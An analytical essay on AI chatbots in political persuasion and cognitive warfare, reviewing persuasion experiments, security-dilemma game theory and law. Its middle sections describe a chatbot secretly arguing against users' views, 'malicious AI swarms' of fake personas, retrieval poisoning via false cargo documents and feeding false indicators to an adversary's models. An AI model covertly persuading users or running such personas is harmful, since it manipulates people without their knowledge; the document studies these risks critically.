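In a Nature paper on real elections, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 US citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then matched each with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025) point out in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that this is roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland the shifts reached ten points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*,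 and about a third of the American effect remained after a month. Americans may have moved less than Canadians and Poles because they already knew so much about Trump.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debaters are more persuasive when they have personal information about their opponents. In the study, 900 people each debated GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference that could have been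 due to chance.

That looked like good evidence for tailoring only because of a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it, the comparison that isolates the data's effect. Their best estimate is still that the data increased the odds by 49 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a slight decrease to more than double. The experiment was too small to show whether the data helped.

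### Facts, profiles and training

Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample and found that tailoring adds little. They tried three ways of giving models personal information, including participants' political affiliation and explanations of their views. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence did more, raising the effect to 10.6 points from 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

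This counts against Green's description of personal data as the ammunition of cognitive warfare but doesn't refute it, because the researchers used survey answers, not stolen medical records. They also assigned people to chatbots at random, so they couldn't measure how much a profile helps an operator choose whom to contact. An operator may gain more by using profiles to find the twenty harbour officials who already dislike a naval exercise than by rewording the same message for each of them.

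Chatbots that argue with many factual claims tend to be less accurate. In the Science study, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all the claims were rated accurate, but when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

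False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the Science and Nature papers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce 22 claims in a few minutes probably makes false ones because it runs short of true ones.

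These inaccuracies hardly matter to a propagandist who doesn't care about the truth, but they matter more for the Alliance Sword that Krewson and Clarke proposed, under which NATO would send true, attributed information to Russian audiences. A chatbot with the most persuasive settings would make six or seven inaccurate claims in an average conversation. NATO could have people or software check each claim first, but the chatbot's arguments would then be slower and less detailed.

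A model's later training affects its persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg's team estimated that using ten times as much computing power to build a model would make it 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. An earlier study found that increasing model size brings diminishing returns (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*).

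A small open-weight model can also be made as persuasive as a leading proprietary one. Hackenburg's team trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most, and had it choose from at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about six points to nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A Chinese or Russian unit could therefore do without the best American models. But the team trained its predictor on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. A covert operation would struggle to collect even a few hundred, because strangers on Telegram rarely complete surveys before and after a conversation.

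### Newer models and human experts

Models have become more persuasive since the first experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no clear difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a video of a person arguing for immigration. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. It found that chatbots raised support for one immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human campaign video. Telling the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models much less persuasive.

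*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the subjects, spent about eight hours on research and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

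Most of that advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When held to the debaters' length and pace, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. Influence operations face a similar limit wherever people write short comments, because a 40-word comment under a fishing blogger's video has no room for 37 claims.

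When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

AI models can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguing from facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised the share who signed.

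The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A campaign against a naval exercise might therefore achieve more by getting existing opponents to protest at the harbour than by converting the navy's supporters. A profile could be useful for this, since the operator has to know who the opponents are.

### Outside a paid survey

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention. Pay doesn't fully explain that attention, because participants in the Science study could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. But they had already chosen to take a survey, unlike a Finnish islander who receives a stranger's message about naval noise.

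Nobody contradicted the chatbot during the conversation, either. In Finland the navy would reply, and so might the local newspaper and the islander's sister.

Participants had no particular reason to suspect a foreign government. Suspecting an AI didn't seem to put people off. In Salvi's debates, those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's side, although they may have guessed it was an AI because the arguments were good. This result may not carry over to a hostile state, which none of these experiments tested as a sender. A state that hides its role can avoid suspicion until someone exposes the account.

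*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment that comes much closer to ordinary use. The participants, 3,160 American voters, first had four weeks to get used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. The other participants used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

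Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of the shift relative to the normal spread of people's views. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, compared with one point for the covert campaign, which could have been chance.

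Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more openings to bring up basic income, but openings were still rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject come up.

Users whose earlier chats suggested they would provide the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to provide the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Covert mentions were also much weaker arguments, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

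The study tested tampering by an AI company with its own product, rather than a foreign office's use of fake accounts. The researchers also paid users to hold at least ten conversations a week, a level of use no propagandist can count on. However, people running fake accounts can look for users who are already arguing about the subject, while the chatbot could address it only when users brought it up.

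### How many people a campaign would change

A simple calculation shows why these details matter:

people changed = audience × share reached × share who engage × average effect × share that lasts

In this example, the six-person office that wants to turn Finns against a naval exercise has an audience of four million adults. It can publish static posts or send private messages inviting people to talk to a chatbot. People count as engaged if they read a post to the end or stay for a full chatbot conversation, which takes about nine minutes. The average effect is the net share of engaged people who change sides.

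All the inputs in the table below are hypothetical. The experiments suggest only that a conversation is about one and a half times as persuasive as a post, and that roughly 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remains after a month. The table uses the same percentage for posts, which is an assumption.

| Step | Static posts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Reached | 5% = 200,000 | 5% = 200,000 |
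| Engage | 10% = 20,000 | 0.1% = 200 |
| Change sides | 6% = 1,200 | 9% = 18 |
| Still changed after a month | 40% = 480 | 40% = about 7 |

The posts persuade 480 people and the conversations persuade seven, because so few people finish a conversation, even though each one is more persuasive than a post. If the office doubled the chatbot's persuasiveness, it would gain only seven more people. About 200 people finish a conversation, so even a chatbot that permanently converted all of them would persuade fewer people than the posts. To match the posts with its ordinary chatbot, the office would have to get one in 15 of the people it reached to stay for the full nine minutes.

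Even with more favorable inputs, reach and engagement would matter most because they vary much more than persuasiveness. Among the Rybar operator's tweets, the most viewed got over 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed. No experiment has found a difference in persuasiveness nearly that large between two competent models. At the table's rates, the most popular meme in the Chinese campaign against Takaichi, which got 108 views, would have changed less than one person's mind.

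The static campaign's total is also small, about one adult in 8,300. That could decide a very close vote but would hardly affect a country's willingness to host a naval exercise. If only a seventh of the effect lasted, as in the longest follow-up, the 480 would fall to about 170.

### The argument over swarms

The calculation treats each person as a separate target of one message. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) argues that influence operations will no longer work this way. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in different voices, adapt to responses, need little supervision and can work across platforms.

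In the Finnish example, thirty invented boat owners might spend a year in local groups discussing engines and diesel prices. They would answer questions, remember people's children and make friends. When the exercise approached, several of them would start saying they were worried about the fish, each in a different way. Because the software costs little to run, it could repeat the message for months and try hundreds of versions.

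Such a swarm would mainly improve reach and engagement. Suppose it reached a fifth of the four million and drew one in 50 of those into a real conversation. At the same rates as before, its 16,000 conversations would change the views of 1,440 people, 576 of them for at least a month. That is slightly more than the static posts achieve, without any improvement in the model's arguments. The main uncertainty is whether machines can get those 16,000 conversations, and low-cost text alone doesn't resolve it. Platforms may delete the boat-owner accounts, and a group of 200 people would probably notice 30 new members.

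Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so many apparently independent voices could also influence readers who never join the conversation. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants changed their attitudes more if they first saw another AI agent accept the argument than if that agent remained unconvinced. The effect was stronger when participants had chatted with the agent beforehand. However, one of the topics was eating habits, and people may be less committed to their views on that than on national security.

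The field experiment provides little evidence that familiarity and repetition build influence over time. Participants had used the chatbot for a month before the persuasion began, and those who trusted it more were not significantly more affected. Weekly surveys also showed no growing effect. But targeted participants averaged only two or three relevant conversations, so this was a weak test of repetition.

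In 2016, one per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this as an example of the limits of human staff, which AI might overcome. It could equally show how hard it is to reach beyond a small audience, which may well be difficult for AI too.

The article presents the harms it describes as conditional, and there is still little evidence that the full system is in use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from groups of fake personas that people still largely direct, and says nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed. The known Russian and Chinese operations are the human-directed kind.

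### Disruption without persuasion

The persuasion experiments mostly measure whether people support a policy, candidate or cause, but military writers often have other goals. Russian reflexive control is meant to lead the victim to a particular decision, which he may make without changing his politics. NATO's competition was for tools to slow an adversary's decisions and break up its unity. A weak result in the experiments therefore doesn't show that AI is bad at causing confusion, delay or distrust.

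Suppose a Finnish harbour master receives a report, apparently from a fishing boat, of a floating mine near the entrance. She thinks it is probably a hoax, but closes the harbour for six hours while a patrol boat checks. The report reached one person and didn't convince her. Under the formula, the number of people changed would be zero, yet the ships are late. If she receives a false report every day for two weeks, she may stop closing the harbour, which would make a real mine more dangerous.

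Schroeder and colleagues describe similar effects on the public. They expect swarms to harass journalists and politicians until some withdraw from public life. They also think some operators would welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to doubt the real ones. Investigators who expose a campaign could therefore help it succeed, even if it had persuaded nobody.

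Covert persuasion in the field study did more to make people wary of the chatbot than to change their views. It changed users' opinions of basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while their sense that the chatbot was biased rose by 0.12 and their willingness to keep using it fell by 0.11. Their overall trust in it didn't measurably fall. In the contest with the debaters, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The follow-up didn't test whether people still believed those claims months later, after most of the shift in opinion had faded.

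Measuring disruption requires a different experiment. Researchers could send one harbour staff twenty AI-generated false warnings, then give that staff and a second one the same genuine warning and compare how long each takes to act. A third staff should first receive twenty false warnings written by people, because hoaxers could close a harbour by telephone before language models existed.

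## How each side's doctrine feeds the others' fears

Nobody outside an armed force can measure what its AI propaganda would do in a crisis, so governments judge the danger mostly by what rival officers write and what rival units try to buy. Many of those officers were themselves writing about a foreign threat. For example, a Russian officer warns that the West is manipulating his country and proposes a response. NATO analysts read the proposal as a threat and recommend their own response. The next Russian officer can then quote that recommendation, and everyone involved may sincerely believe he is only reacting.

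NATO's concept starts from how adversaries manipulate opinion. In 2021 Andrei Ilnitsky made the opposite accusation, that the West was already waging mental war on Russia. In 2025 a think tank run by Xinhua, China's state news agency, accused the United States of using cognitive warfare to colonise other people's minds. PLA authors also treat American practice as something to match. The April 2026 commentary cited the American air campaign against Iran as evidence that embracing AI was necessary. Sam Gray of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office argues that the United States needs new tools because it is behind.

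The fears are older than most of these texts. Russia's 2000 information security doctrine already emphasised foreign psychological influence, so Moscow would probably worry about the West even if NATO had never used the word "cognitive". But NATO's newer writing gives Moscow official wording to quote in support of its suspicion.

### The Pentagon's reports on China

The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress turn PLA writing into an official American account of the threat. In the 2022 edition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon report warns that China may wield AI*, officials wrote that the PLA sought "mind dominance", by which they meant using propaganda as a weapon to change another country's social system. Some of the detail came from individual authors, such as a PLA researcher who had suggested that AI should run a network of bots, write their posts and choose when to publish them. The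 officials added that such a system would make propaganda more plausible and better targeted if the PLA built it.

The 2024 edition gave a more practical reason to expect the PLA to want generative AI, its shortage of people who knew foreign languages and cultures. A year later, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), officials wrote that language models are useful for "synthetic content tailoring to assist influence operations", which doesn't show that the PLA uses them this way. The officials were more confident about Taiwan, writing that Beijing "almost certainly" considers cognitive domain operations a key part of its pressure campaign there.

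The 2025 edition of the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* also covers actual operations. During exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, accounts based in China impersonated Taiwanese officials, and drones dropped leaflets on the island of Kinmen warning against resistance. In August 2024, Spamouflage accounts tried to spread a deepfake of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs. This is better evidence than a researcher's suggestion, but little of it concerns the PLA's use of AI, because leaflets don't require a language model and the Pentagon links Spamouflage to China's police ministry.

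Pentagon officials also see a partly defensive motive in Chinese influence operations. They judge that Beijing wants to pre-empt what it sees as an American effort to contain China through alliances, and to draw American partners towards China. In the preface to their report, they write, "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China", and promise more contact between the two militaries.

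Chinese readers might not find this reassuring. The day before the report came out, the Pentagon announced that military and civilian staff would get xAI's Grok models and live information from X, which it said would provide "a decisive information advantage". Some staff may use Grok for routine work such as summarising meetings, but a Chinese analyst would notice that the American military was gaining a model and a live view of a platform where both countries run operations.

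### What quotation adds

American readers often learn about Chinese texts second- or third-hand, and the retelling can make the texts sound more definite. According to an article for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, fighting at machine speed is "exactly what the PLA plans to do". The source is a 2023 journal paper by one research team at a PLA university. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon's 2024 survey had revealed "for the first time" extensive preparations for information warfare, including deepfakes, but the 2022 edition had already discussed the PLA's interest in deepfakes.

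The Senate committee's complaint about the Pentagon's muddled terms changed in a similar way. The headline of HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare* attributes that comparison to the committee, but the short summary below it describes a failure to define the field and doesn't compare the two countries' abilities.

Old quotations can also take on new meanings. The Washington Times reported a presentation in which a China expert supported his account of cognitive warfare with Mao's remark that the Red Army fights "not merely for the sake of fighting". Mao was writing in 1929 about winning over and arming the Chinese masses during a civil war. Some Chinese terms are also ambiguous in translation. The *wangjun* in GoLaxy's Taiwan report could be bots or paid commenters, and a PLA article about *renzhi* may concern only how a Chinese commander reads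 a map.

A Chinese analyst could compile an equally alarming file on the United States. Gray says his office wants to "disrupt the cognition and the thinking ability of an adversary or person". An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, urges American forces to use deepfakes for their own objectives, and describes a scenario in which hackers break into North Korea's communications and use deepfakes to launch a nuclear strike. *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns*, from the Pentagon-sponsored information centre CSIAC, would support the analyst's case by its title alone. The analyst could truthfully introduce all this with "American military writers have stated", but would be wrong to conclude that US forces plan to fake a North Korean launch order, just as an American would be wrong to treat every PLA researcher's suggestion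 as an order.

### Whether attack is easier, and whether anyone can tell

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the classic account of how such fears grow, explains that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, even when none of them wants to expand. The severity of the problem depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

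Jervis wrote about armies and missiles, but one of his examples is close to cognitive warfare. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise politics in the Italian states, because a revolution there could encourage groups inside Austria. Britain could take a calmer view because its own politics were stable. Since the protests of 2011, Russia's leaders have been in something like Austria's position. An accurate report of a rigged election can threaten them, so a truthful NATO message may alarm Moscow as much as a false one.

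Jervis judges whether attack is easier by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Language models have made propaganda very cheap to write, and a careful rebuttal still takes work. But a post without readers needs no rebuttal, and the known posts in the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi found hardly any audience. Defence seems to have the advantage when the attacker's aim is to change what a population believes.

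Disruption is different because a false report of a sea mine costs far less to write than the resulting harbour closure costs the harbour's users. The attacker keeps that advantage until the harbour finds a cheap way to check reports.

Jervis also asks whether striking first gives an advantage. Unlike a missile strike, which may destroy the other side's missiles, posting first doesn't stop a rival from posting back, so a crisis creates less pressure to rush. But convincing accounts take months or years to build up, and text planted for language models needs time to reach their training data, so a state that wants to use either in a war has to prepare in peacetime. A rival that discovers the accounts can't tell whether their owner is saving them for a war or plans to use them soon.

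Defensive tools are also hard to tell from offensive ones. Taiwan's defence ministry, for example, could test fifty rumours on a simulation of 2,000 conscripts, find the ones most likely to make soldiers desert, and prepare rebuttals. The PLA could use the same simulation to choose which rumours to spread. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* proposes offensive information operations in which AI agents keep an up-to-date map of the sources people use in a target country. An agency looking for hostile networks at home would want much the same software.

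At disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks this goes too far, because a fort can't cross a border and a weapon that depends on surprise is nearly always meant for attack. AI has rough equivalents of both. A rule that officers must phone back to confirm an unusual order protects them from deepfakes and threatens nobody. A stock of fake personas posing as foreign citizens is useful only while its targets don't know about it. Unlike a fort, however, the personas are stored on a server, where other states can't easily see them.

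Even a clearly defensive measure can support an attack. Jervis cites a German minister who predicted in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could no longer come to their aid. China blocks most Western social media at home while Chinese operators post on it abroad. Beijing can describe the blocking as protection, but to Washington it looks like a way for China to attack without much fear of a response in kind.

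NATO wouldn't reassure Moscow much by buying software to find covert Russian accounts. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every kind of state buys defensive equipment, so a peaceful one has to make large concessions to show that it is different. NATO could make such a concession by publishing a list of its own covert accounts, if it has any.

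Mass persuasion therefore resembles the second of Jervis's four possible worlds, where nobody can tell attack from defence but defence is easier. He thinks states can usually tolerate this because they do not need to react quickly. Deceiving commanders in a crisis is closer to his first and worst world, where attack and defence are also indistinguishable but attack is easier.

### A two-state example

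Suppose State A and State B each decide every year whether to run a covert AI influence unit against the other. The numbers are invented. A state that runs a unit loses 3 points a year and gains 1. Facing a rival's unit means losing 6 points, but having its own unit reduces that loss by 4, perhaps because people who make fakes get good at spotting them. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

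| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −6, −2 |
| A builds | −2, −6 | −4, −4 |

A does best by doing whatever B does. If B holds back, holding back gives A 0 instead of −2, and if B builds, building gives A −4 instead of −6. Jervis calls this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they stay at their posts but lose the stag if one runs after a rabbit. Restraint is stable while each side trusts the other enough. With these numbers, A should build once it thinks B is more likely than not to be building. An alarming mistranslation that moved A's estimate from 40 to 60 per cent would be enough to end the restraint.

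The outcome also depends on what officials believe such a unit can do. The next table, which shows only A's results, varies the gain from attacking and the protection a state gets from its own unit. The cost stays at 3 and the harm at 6.

| | Gain 1, protection 4 | Gain 4, protection 4 | Gain 1, protection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Both build | −4 | −1 | −7 |
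| Only B builds | −6 | −6 | −6 |

If the gain is 4, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and end up at −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the gain and the protection are both only 1, A does worse by building in either case, so it should hold back even if it is certain that B is cheating.

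Covert AI persuasion has had little measured effect so far, which suggests that the last column is the most realistic for changing public opinion. But governments act on their beliefs, and a contractor who exaggerates what a product can do may lead a government customer into the situation described in the middle column.

The harm from B's unit is 6 in every column, so that figure alone can't settle whether A should build its own. A frightened government should ask how much of that harm its own propaganda unit would prevent. Suppose that, in the first column, a team that only detects fakes could prevent the same 4 points of harm at a cost of 1. Against a hostile B, A would end up at −3 instead of −4, without giving B anything new to fear.

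Restraint can survive even in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the two sides face each other year after year and each would respond to a breach by building permanently. A state that cheats gets 1 a year until its rival finds out, and −1 a year from then on, so slow detection makes cheating much more tempting. If discovery takes one year, cheating leaves the state no better off as long as it values each year at least half as much as the year before. If discovery takes five years, that minimum rises to 87 per cent.

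Officials sometimes fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Arguments that the United States must catch up in cognitive warfare often leave out mutual restraint too.

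### Whether it is an arms race

Small Wars Journal has published versions of the race argument. A December 2025 article described AI as the fulcrum of a seesaw, with East and West at either end. *Cognitive Warfare Below the Threshold*, published in July 2026, argued that adversaries were moving faster than American doctrine. There is some evidence for a race. Officials and officers on several sides point to their rivals, and the PLA and US Special Operations Command have both sought deepfakes and simulated populations.

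In the first two columns of the example, both states lose by building. The seesaw is therefore a poor comparison, because one end always rises when the other falls.

In an arms race, each side would also buy less if the other did. That is hard to show here, because the sums are mostly small or unpublished and many buyers have reasons that don't involve a foreign rival. Chinese buyers with domestic aims would keep buying even if the Pentagon stopped. Chinese cities, for example, buy accounts on Western platforms to contain local scandals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* describes China's cognitive warfare as serving the Party's hold on power at home as well as deterring enemies abroad.

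American behavior doesn't fit the race model well either. The US government has closed several offices that look for foreign propaganda, though a government driven mainly by fear of it would strengthen them. Meanwhile, parts of the Pentagon are seeking tools to run influence operations.

Jervis's theory suggests that a race over mass persuasion would slow down by itself. If defence is cheaper than attack, each side can answer the other's increase with a smaller one. An extra $100 million might prompt a reply of $50 million, then $25 million, until spending levelled off. That would change if one side came to believe that a new system could sway a population, because it would no longer feel able to wait.

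"Arms race" is therefore too strong a term for now. "Security dilemma" fits better because it requires only that each side's precautions frighten the other, and the texts give good evidence of that. The choice of label also matters in practice, because a budget official who hears that the country is losing a race will ask how quickly it can spend and may never ask whether the capability works.

### How deception could widen a conflict

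In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He said his own staff had played tricks on him with deepfakes that outsiders probably couldn't have spotted. Defense One's headline, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, goes further than the remarks it quoted. Bradley said that doubt about what is true would make it harder for Americans to achieve the "unity of effort" they need to prevent or resist an attack. That would make a large war more likely only if an adversary noticed the disunity and decided to exploit it.

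Suppose Chinese ships gather near Taiwan and Washington shows its allies satellite pictures of troops boarding. If Tokyo and Manila spend three days arguing about whether the pictures are real, Beijing may conclude that the allies won't act together. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point warns that once fighting has started, fake footage could cancel the strategic effect of a successful American strike, and intelligence agencies might have to declassify secrets to be believed.

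The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, warns that audiences may eventually stop believing any source. But doubt can also prevent a war. A president who knows that videos are easy to fake may wait for confirmation before he retaliates for the apparent sinking of a ship. Waiting carries little risk if the sinking was an isolated attack, but possibly a great deal if missiles might follow within the hour.

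An AI mistake can bring two countries close to fighting even if nobody caused it deliberately. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. The account comes from an unnamed source, who told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war". No known evidence suggests that anyone planted the error, but somebody could try to cause a similar one by publishing false cargo documents where a model would retrieve them.

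Some proposed defences would add to this risk. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends feeding false indicators into open sources to disrupt the PLA's machine-learning models, so that Chinese commanders can't rely on their predictions. American officers might, for example, plant false signs that tanker aircraft are moving to Guam so that the PLA's model gets the next exercise wrong. The model might instead predict an imminent American attack, and an anxious commander might believe it.

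New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) argues for better military deception, partly to keep democracies from becoming victims of it. This reasoning has some merit, because people who practise deception learn how it works. But any other country could give the same reason, and a rival watching the practice can't tell whether the motive is defensive.

### Law, company rules and verification

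International law forbids little of this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that unlawful intervention involves coercion over matters a state may decide freely. Threatening to release a minister's stolen letters unless she changes her vote might qualify. Persuading Finns to oppose a naval exercise by posing as a fisherman probably wouldn't, because it forces no one to do anything. Some lawyers argue that deception on a large enough scale can deprive voters of a free choice, but states haven't agreed on how large that scale must be.

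The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its members to ban propaganda for war. The United States ratified it with a reservation protecting free speech, and China has signed but not ratified it. Most posts in known operations don't call for war, but discuss things like electricity bills or a politician's character. The laws of war allow ruses, including false information about where an attack will come, but armies may not fake a surrender to kill or capture the troops who accept it.

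A new treaty would face a basic disagreement about what to limit. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations under which countries would curb information that undermined one another's political and social stability. Western governments thought it would legitimise censorship. In Moscow's view, a treaty that restricted fake accounts but allowed foreign reporting on Russian elections would not address the more serious threat.

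Companies have stricter rules than governments. OpenAI bans covert influence operations and closes the accounts it catches. Its rules don't bind a PLA unit that runs DeepSeek or a modified Llama on its own network, and open-weight models good enough for influence operations are already on too many computers for anyone to recall them. Military customers also have leverage over the companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly over two limits the company wanted to keep on military use of its models. The limits concerned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so the dispute did little to settle how a military may influence foreign opinion.

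Exposure might deter some operations, and Bradley called "early credible illumination" of hostile behaviour a critical advantage. The United States has lost much of its capacity to expose them. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that "we are largely flying blind" and that the structures protecting the domestic environment no longer exist, naming the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center and programmes at the aid agency USAID. The official said analysts elsewhere in government may now keep quiet because the subject won't help their careers.

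In the two-state example, a government that loses such offices takes longer to discover a breach, which makes cheating more attractive to its rival. The closures may also worry Beijing, because a country that gives up detection while seeking influence tools looks less defensive, even if it closed the offices for domestic political reasons.

Private groups have taken over some of the work. Nextgov's *Inside America’s next information war* (2025) describes how Maggie Feldman-Piltch turned to adult content creators who had noticed new subscribers among the North Korean soldiers sent to Russia. She asked them to open a refrigerator on camera or casually mention a doctor's appointment, presumably to show the soldiers how people live elsewhere. A North Korean officer who noticed could not easily tell whether this was a private initiative or an American military operation. Every side would constantly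 face the same problem under a treaty between governments.

Limits on generative AI in cognitive warfare would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the same model can write tourism adverts and propaganda, and its owner can copy it in minutes. Talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent, even though those weapons are physical objects. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that after more than a decade of discussion under a UN convention there is still no broadly accepted definition of the whole class. An expert group recently agreed on a definition for lethal systems, but Lundgren and Wood consider it too broad.

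They also describe how Britain's defence ministry long used a definition so strict that the ministry could say it had no such weapons. Governments could easily do the same with cognitive warfare. NATO might define it as covert, which would exclude the openly attributed messages of the proposed Alliance Sword. Beijing might exclude its own censorship by defining cognitive warfare as anything that threatens social stability.

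A much narrower promise might work, such as one not to imitate the other side's national leaders or nuclear commanders during a crisis. Both sides would gain from it, and the person imitated would usually know at once that a recording was fake. That person would still need a quick way to tell the other side, because the promise wouldn't bind hoaxers. American and Chinese commanders have a video link, which they used in September 2024. But later that year, according to the Department of Defense, the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defence secretary and ignored a request by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a call.
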